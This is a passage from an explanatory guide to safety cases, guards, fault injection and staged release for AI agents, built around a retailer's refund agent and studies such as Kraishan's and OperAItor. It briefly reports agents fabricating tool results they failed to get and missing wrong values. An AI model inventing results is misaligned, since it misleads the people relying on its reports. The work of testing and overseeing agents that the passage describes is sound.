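Refunds normally total $300,000 a day, and the payment service pauses them if they reach $330,000 in any 24 hours. An error costing more than $1,250 an hour therefore reaches the cap within 24 hours, after costing at most $30,000. Staff find a slower error in the next morning's sample and stop it within an hour, so it lasts at most 25 hours and costs at most $31,250.

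| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the cap | A list of all credentials that can move money | Someone creates another credential |
| The cap leaves room for at most $50,000 of wrongful refunds | Two years of daily refund totals | Normal refunds fall below $280,000 on a quiet day |
| The morning sample reveals slow errors | Staff find wrong refunds that managers have planted | **Weakest assumption:** the records that staff check against are correct |
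| Staff can stop payments within an hour | Results of monthly pause drills | Nobody is on duty on a Sunday |

The sample should reveal an error that costs $1,250 an hour, because about nine of the 100 refunds would be wrong instead of the usual one or none. An error that costs less per hour would be harder to notice each morning, but it would also take longer to reach the limit.

The marked assumption is the one that caused all three systems in the experiments to fail. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner records 20 returns an hour for items that never arrived. The software pays the refunds, and staff who check the sample approve them because they see the same false record. At $1,000 an hour, the loss passes $50,000 after 50 hours without reaching the cap.

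To guard against this, someone could check the shelves each morning for 50 of the items returned the day before. With the faulty scanner, about six would be missing. If the retailer can't do this, it should narrow the claim to exclude false warehouse records, so that managers know about the gap.

The quiet-day defeater is easier to deal with, because the retailer can lower the cap when it expects fewer refunds. It can also monitor the assumption with an alert for when normal refunds fall below $280,000. Such an alert would be a *safety performance indicator*, which warns when a smaller claim stops being true. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends using these indicators.

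The case covers only the retailer's money. Wrongly declined claims need a separate limit and argument.

### Trusting the model as little as possible

Nothing in the safety case depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems should be built this way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A critical system needs strong grounds for believing that it will rarely fail. Testing alone can't supply them, since showing that an airliner is safe enough would take about 115,000 years of failure-free running.
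2. Engineers normally fill the gap by understanding how the system works and showing that it contains few faults.
3. Nobody understands the inside of a large learned model well enough to do this.
4. The safety argument should therefore rely on simpler parts around the model, which engineers can understand and test by conventional means.

A guard needs accurate information about the world, which can be hard to get. A conventional navigation system can determine whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a guard that checks whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian may have to rely on another AI model to detect the pedestrian.

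Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for such systems. Only the four with a conventionally built backup guard can support a strong safety argument for the whole system. A guard that uses the main model's view of the world can't support one, because both may miss the same pedestrian. Combining two different perception models helps, but the argument remains weak. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the Cruise collision and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

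The extra AI checks are still useful. A simple backup may brake hard for a cardboard box, but it steps in less often if an AI check handles most problems first. In the retailer's design, the cap is the backup, and an AI check on individual refunds would make it pause everyone's payments less often.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best when a simple rule can define the harm. The retailer has no such rule for identifying customers whose claims are unusual but valid, so it still depends on a good model, sampling and appeals to give them the refunds they deserve. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that making the AI itself more trustworthy has merit, and describe a spectrum between the two approaches.

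### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A team that sets out to show its system is safe may mainly notice evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. A Ministry of Defence team managed the work, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that this work had missed the best chance to prevent the accident. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and a careful reader could have found large gaps in the case.

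Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, later argued that the format encourages this bias, and that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. This is a serious objection, because the retailer's team could easily have written the $50,000 case without asking whether the warehouse records were right.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short, and having the people who run the system write them. Bloomfield and Rushby instead say that a strong case should be *indefeasible*, which roughly means that no realistic new information would overturn its conclusion. They also say that critics should examine the case by arguing against it.

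A list of defeaters is a place to record those criticisms, but a team under pressure to launch may list only the ones it has already answered. The retailer should ask someone who gains nothing from the launch to write the defeaters, and give that person the power to delay it. This critic would look for ways the system could lose $60,000 instead of reasons it is safe. That won't remove the bias entirely, because the critic may share the team's assumptions.

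### What standards ask of the architecture

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. The main international guidance on AI in such systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which was still current in August 2026. India has adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 favors an architecture that stays safe when the AI fails, rather than one that relies only on improving the AI.

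The report describes several such architectures. A conventional backup can take over, a supervisor can keep the AI's output within safe limits, or several models can vote. The report also warns that if the limits are very tight, the AI can end up doing little more than copying the limiter, which removes the reason for using the AI.

How much evidence a design needs depends partly on what the AI does. If the AI makes decisions inside a safety function and existing methods can't analyse it, the report identifies no sufficient set of methods. If engineers isolate the AI so that it can't affect the safety function, they can use the existing standards whatever kind of AI it is, which gives them a practical reason to isolate it.

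The successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI explains that existing functional safety standards don't fully address AI. Part 1, which DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page lists as a project, covers architectures, methods and processes. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains the examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

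For automated driving, UL 4600 asks companies for a safety case. It doesn't prescribe a design, as Koopman explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added self-driving trucks and was still the newest in June 2026. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, so a company could meet them all and still have an inadequate safety case. The committee met in April to discuss revisions, including an example safety case, according to CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

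Safety cases are also becoming part of international vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after release.

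Medical device rules focus more on evidence and changes than on a particular architecture, apart from ISO 14971's preference for removing hazards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree certain updates in advance through a change control plan, described in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change covered by the plan needs no new marketing application. This favours designs in which a manufacturer can replace the model without altering the safeguards.

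The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a 2025 draft. An undated FDA priority list puts finishing it on the B-list, behind the agency's top priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is again among the guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. Under such a framework, a manufacturer could lower a device's risk by having a doctor confirm each order before it takes effect.

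## Testing the safeguards and releasing in stages

According to the retailer's safety case, no single incident costs more than $50,000. This holds only if all of the case's assumptions are true, and the team can test each one. For example, to check that staff can stop payments within an hour, a manager can stage an overpayment on a Sunday and time how long payments continue.

In one of IMDA's examples, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, showed users only the data they were entitled to see. The testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and gradually worked towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the agent's answers with those an authorized account received, which can reveal a leak that isn't obvious from the answer alone.

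### Causing faults on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately creating a fault to see how the system responds. Many safeguards act only when something goes wrong, so ordinary use doesn't show whether they work. The retailer can connect a copy of its system to a payment service that moves no money, inject faults into the copy, and have real staff answer the alerts.

For each fault, the team measures how long detection takes, how much is lost before payments stop, and whether the records are correct after recovery. It should set the pass criteria before testing, or it may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

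| Fault | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model output | Make the agent approve 83 late returns an hour | The deadline check in software blocks all of them |
| Failed tool | Let the payment service pay, but drop its reply | Each customer gets exactly one refund, and the order records are correct within an hour |
| Stale data | Give the agent last year's returns policy | The harness rejects the policy before the agent decides a claim |
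| Lost logs | Stop the log from saving new entries | Payments stop within 15 minutes, and staff can identify every refund paid in that time |
| Absent reviewer | Duplicate $3,000 of refunds an hour, and let nobody answer the alert | The payment service pauses the agent within 90 minutes, after losing at most $4,500 |
| False warehouse record | Record 20 returns an hour for items that never arrived | Staff find the error the next morning and stop payments within 25 hours, after losing at most $25,000 |

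The last test targets the weakest assumption in the safety case. The retailer will probably fail it unless someone checks the shelves each morning.

### What agents do when their tools fail

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, and made one tool fail partway through. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

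The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms.

Two remedies didn't help. Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check every tool result, but their detection rate hardly changed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often, but recovered at about the same rate.

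A model judged from the agents' text whether they had noticed the fault, and it agreed with a person in 86% of the trials that both assessed. The six models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may notice more faults. Still, the retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to spot a wrong price or date. Software should check such values before the agent receives them.

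Kraishan also found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. A team that compared each faulty run with a single fault-free run would have blamed the other faults for ordinary variation.

*AgentCheck* (2026) changes one tool response, keeps the others constant, and compares the result with a clean run. After a fix, the developer can repeat the identical fault. That makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but the developer should repeat both the clean and the faulty runs several times.

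An agent may also invent the result it failed to get. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested this with nine types of fault and 30 tasks, using a real file system and database. When a second model checked the agent's work against the tools' actual outputs, the agent invented fewer results and recovered correctly more often.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the harness instead of the model. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them while injecting ten kinds of fault, including crashes and failed log writes. Three simpler harnesses each carried out an action more than once in 117 of the 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. The full version, which kept a durable record of actions and gave each action a fixed reference, did so in none of them.

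When Xu turned off the step that compares the harness's record with the outside system after a crash, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the retailer's case, nobody would be paid twice, but staff would have to look up every interrupted payment.

The full harness handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which hardly matters to a retailer with seven requests a minute. A bigger problem is that failed log writes left 75 of 100 trials unresolved, because the harness did not mark an action as complete without a record of it. The retailer therefore has to decide how long payments may continue without logs, and the 15-minute pass mark makes that decision explicit.

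### Checking advice to a chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested whether checks on an agent's actions lead to better results. They simulated a chemical plant and let agents respond to its faults, for example by starting a spare pump. A separate safety system, which the agents couldn't bypass, shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. The agents had to fix each fault before it caused a shutdown.

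The checks included *gates* from ADMITBench, a framework for judging whether an AI system's advice to an industrial plant is fit to act on. The gates are fixed rules. They ask whether the agent has cited real evidence, recognized the hazard, stayed within its authority and followed the plant's procedures. The researchers compared five arrangements:

- no check beyond whether the plant could carry out the command;
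- a second language model as judge;
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes;
- the gates;
- the gates plus a simulation.

They ran each arrangement with four models on 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios, at an assumed total cost of $399,000. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, benefited most from the gates:

| Check on Llama's actions | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
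|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Second language model | 15 |
| Gates | 7 |

With the other three models, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios when a check was in place. But for one of them, Qwen3 8B, the plant stopped more often with the gates than with no check. The gates often rejected proposals for incomplete paperwork, such as a missing procedural step. The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of whether the gates helped. The retailer should likewise set its pass marks in hours and dollars rather than in refused requests.

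The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences could be due to chance. They also paused the simulated plant while the agent and the checks worked. Decisions using GPT-5 nano took an average of 28 seconds with the gates and about two minutes with the simulation. In a real plant, the fault would have worsened during that time.

In four scenarios where cooling failed, none of the single actions evaluated could have kept the plant within safe limits, so the separate shutdown system still mattered however good the agent was.

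### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Engineers therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials. The retailer would need the following:

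| Claim | Clean trials | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pause drill fails less than 1 time in 10 | 30 | 2.5 years of monthly drills |
| Fewer than 1 request in 10,000 leads the agent to reveal another customer's order | 30,000 | 3 days of requests |
| The agent misplaces a decimal point less than once in two years | 22 million | 6 years of requests |

If one trial fails, the number required in the second row rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. Even if none fail, a leak could happen almost every day, so the retailer also needs to limit which orders the agent can read. The payment cap in the third row is so useful because the team can check in a few minutes that the payment service accepts $500 and refuses $501 and $50,000.

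The rule requires independent trials. If the team sends the same 300 requests 100 times each, it has 30,000 runs but only 300 different requests. An agent that mishandles gift receipts will pass every time if none of the 300 mentions one. The bound for the range of requests customers send is closer to 3/300, or 1%, and it holds only if the team chose the 300 at random.

In Kraishan's data, the 374 trials with wrong values came from only 24 tasks. If the trials had been independent, the 95% interval for the detection rate would have run from about 54% to 64%. Accounting for the shared tasks widens it to 45.7% to 71.2%, so the 374 trials gave about as much information about the detection rate as 57 independent ones.

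IMDA recommends running the same test several times, with small changes where needed, to see whether the agent behaves consistently. If the agent pays a claim in seven out of ten runs, the team has found a problem that a single run could easily miss.

Huang and colleagues point out that once a hidden test case has guided a repair, later evaluations need fresh cases. If the retailer fixes the gift receipt problem and repeats the same tests, passing them shows that the fix works on those receipts, but it is weaker evidence about faults the team hasn't seen.

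### From watching to full release

Real requests are the best source of varied cases, but testing on them exposes customers to errors. A *staged release* limits that exposure by giving the agent more work only after it has done well with less. Each stage needs a limit on losses, a rule for when to stop, and a tested way to return to the previous stage.

Huang and colleagues recommend testing the agent first on old cases or through *shadow running*, in which it makes decisions on real work but can't act on them. At the retailer, staff would decide every request as usual while a program listed the cases where the agent disagreed. Someone would have to review these cases, because the staff are sometimes wrong. Three days would provide 30,000 requests, although requests from March would be of little use for predicting how the agent would handle returns after Christmas.

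Shadow running also misses errors that arise only when the agent acts. The agent makes no payments, so a slow reply can't cause it to pay twice, and customers can't learn which photographs it accepts. The next stage therefore has to involve small amounts of real money.

At full scale, an agent that misreads the return deadline pays 2,000 wrong refunds a day. Suppose the deadline check in software has failed too, and the agent handles a random 1% of requests. The loss is

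2,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $1,000 a day,

or about $42 an hour. It would take 50 days to reach $50,000, compared with 12 hours at full scale. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the error would cost $30,000 instead of $3 million.

A plan for the release might look like this:

| Stage | Requests the agent acts on | Misread rule, if nothing stops it | Loss limit | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | $0 | $0 | The agent repeats one serious mistake |
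| 1% | 100 a day | $1,000 a day | $2,000 | Staff find three wrong payments with one cause |
| 10% | 1,000 a day | $10,000 a day | $15,000 | Five of 100 sampled payments are wrong |
| Full release | 10,000 a day | $100,000 a day | $50,000 | Five of 100 sampled payments are wrong, or a cap trips |

At the 1% stage, staff can decide all 100 of the agent's daily requests again from scratch in five hours. About 20 of the agent's 80 payments would be wrong, so staff would find the misread rule on the first day.

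The caps have to increase at each stage. At 1%, the agent should pay about $3,000 a day, so a daily cap of $330,000 would allow 110 times the normal amount. A cap of $5,000 would limit the excess to $2,000.

Handing the work back to staff also gets harder at each stage. If the 1% stage goes wrong, staff can take over with five extra hours of work a day, but at 10% they need 50. The retailer should practise this handover before each increase, and shouldn't reassign its refund staff as soon as the agent seems to be doing well.

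A small stage can easily miss rare errors. A month at 1% covers 3,000 requests, so a month without a serious failure shows only that such failures affect fewer than 1 request in 1,000. A small stage also won't reveal problems caused by high volume, such as the backlog that Waymo's remote assistants faced during the San Francisco blackout.

IMDA suggests choosing the first users, tools and systems by risk. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with AI coding agents. It first gave them only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems. It also didn't let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections. Developers in other agencies come next, followed by outside contractors.

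The first phase revealed network problems and showed that developers were getting too many approval requests. GovTech then let them choose sandboxes in which an agent could run some commands without asking.

This is probably safer than a random 1%, but the findings apply less well to later users. Trained employees working on low-risk systems may never make the mistakes that contractors will. GovTech will therefore learn some things only when the contractors start, and should watch them as closely as it watched its first users.

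### When the model changes

When the model's developer publishes a better version after the release, the earlier trials cover only the old one. The new version might make half as many errors overall and still misread a deadline that the old one read correctly, so it should start again with shadow running while the old version continues to handle requests.

The team also has to know when the model changes. Huang and colleagues caution that a name such as "gpt-4" doesn't identify one fixed version of a model. The retailer should ask its supplier for a fixed version, or at least for notice of updates.

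When the model changes, tests of the agent's decisions, its confidence scores and any second model that reviews them need repeating, because the results can change. The test of the payment service's $500 limit doesn't need repeating, since the service will reject a $501 request whichever model sends it.

IMDA recommends reviewing a system after changes to its model, tools or business conditions, and suggests that minor changes, such as refining a prompt, can have a lighter review. That seems risky as a general rule, because rewording a single sentence about return deadlines could cause 2,000 wrong payments a day. The retailer should base the depth of each review on how much the change could affect.

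### Is it cheaper to find errors early?

In 2001 Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. The usual explanation is that developers build on early mistakes. One wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and the manual.

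Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and didn't find it. Mistakes in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix when developers found them in a requirements review, and 24 minutes when they found them in system testing. The slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes after a requirements review and at least 126 minutes after system testing. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and none came close to a factor of 100.

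They also traced nearly every citation of the effect to Boehm's 1981 book or related work, which drew on projects from the 1970s. Since then, better tools have made it easier to change old code.

The study has important limits. Its data stop before delivery, so it didn't test the comparison that Boehm and Basili made. Menzies and colleagues fairly reply that earlier reports showed large increases even before delivery. But companies such as IBM and Toshiba have reported ratios above 100 for large projects after delivery. Neither company published the data behind its figure. All 171 projects also followed the Team Software Process, which encourages developers to find mistakes early, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it.

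A different argument is that some failures can't appear until people use the system. IMDA says that when agents work together, coordination problems may emerge only over time and under realistic conditions. The retailer's customers could also start faking photographs once they learn that the agent accepts them. Testers can try only the tricks they think of, which might include fake photographs but can't include anything nobody has invented yet.

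Much of this dispute is easier to settle if we separate the cost of repairing an error from the cost of the harm it causes. Suppose correcting the misread deadline takes $200 of staff time, whether the team finds it during design or after release, as the work of Menzies and colleagues would suggest. Finding it late also costs $100,000 for every day of wrong refunds. Even if the late repair cost 100 times as much, or $20,000, it would cost less than five hours of those refunds.

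Railway announced its fix for API deletions a week after PocketOS lost its database, so the fix was probably not very hard, but two other customers had already lost volumes.

The findings of Menzies and colleagues are therefore a reason not to spend months perfecting a design on paper when a prototype would reveal the same mistakes. They don't justify letting customers find those mistakes, because the study measured developers' time, not the errors' effects on anyone else. The argument that some failures appear only in use doesn't justify it either, but it does support shadow running and small stages, where the retailer can discover a misread deadline for about $1,000.
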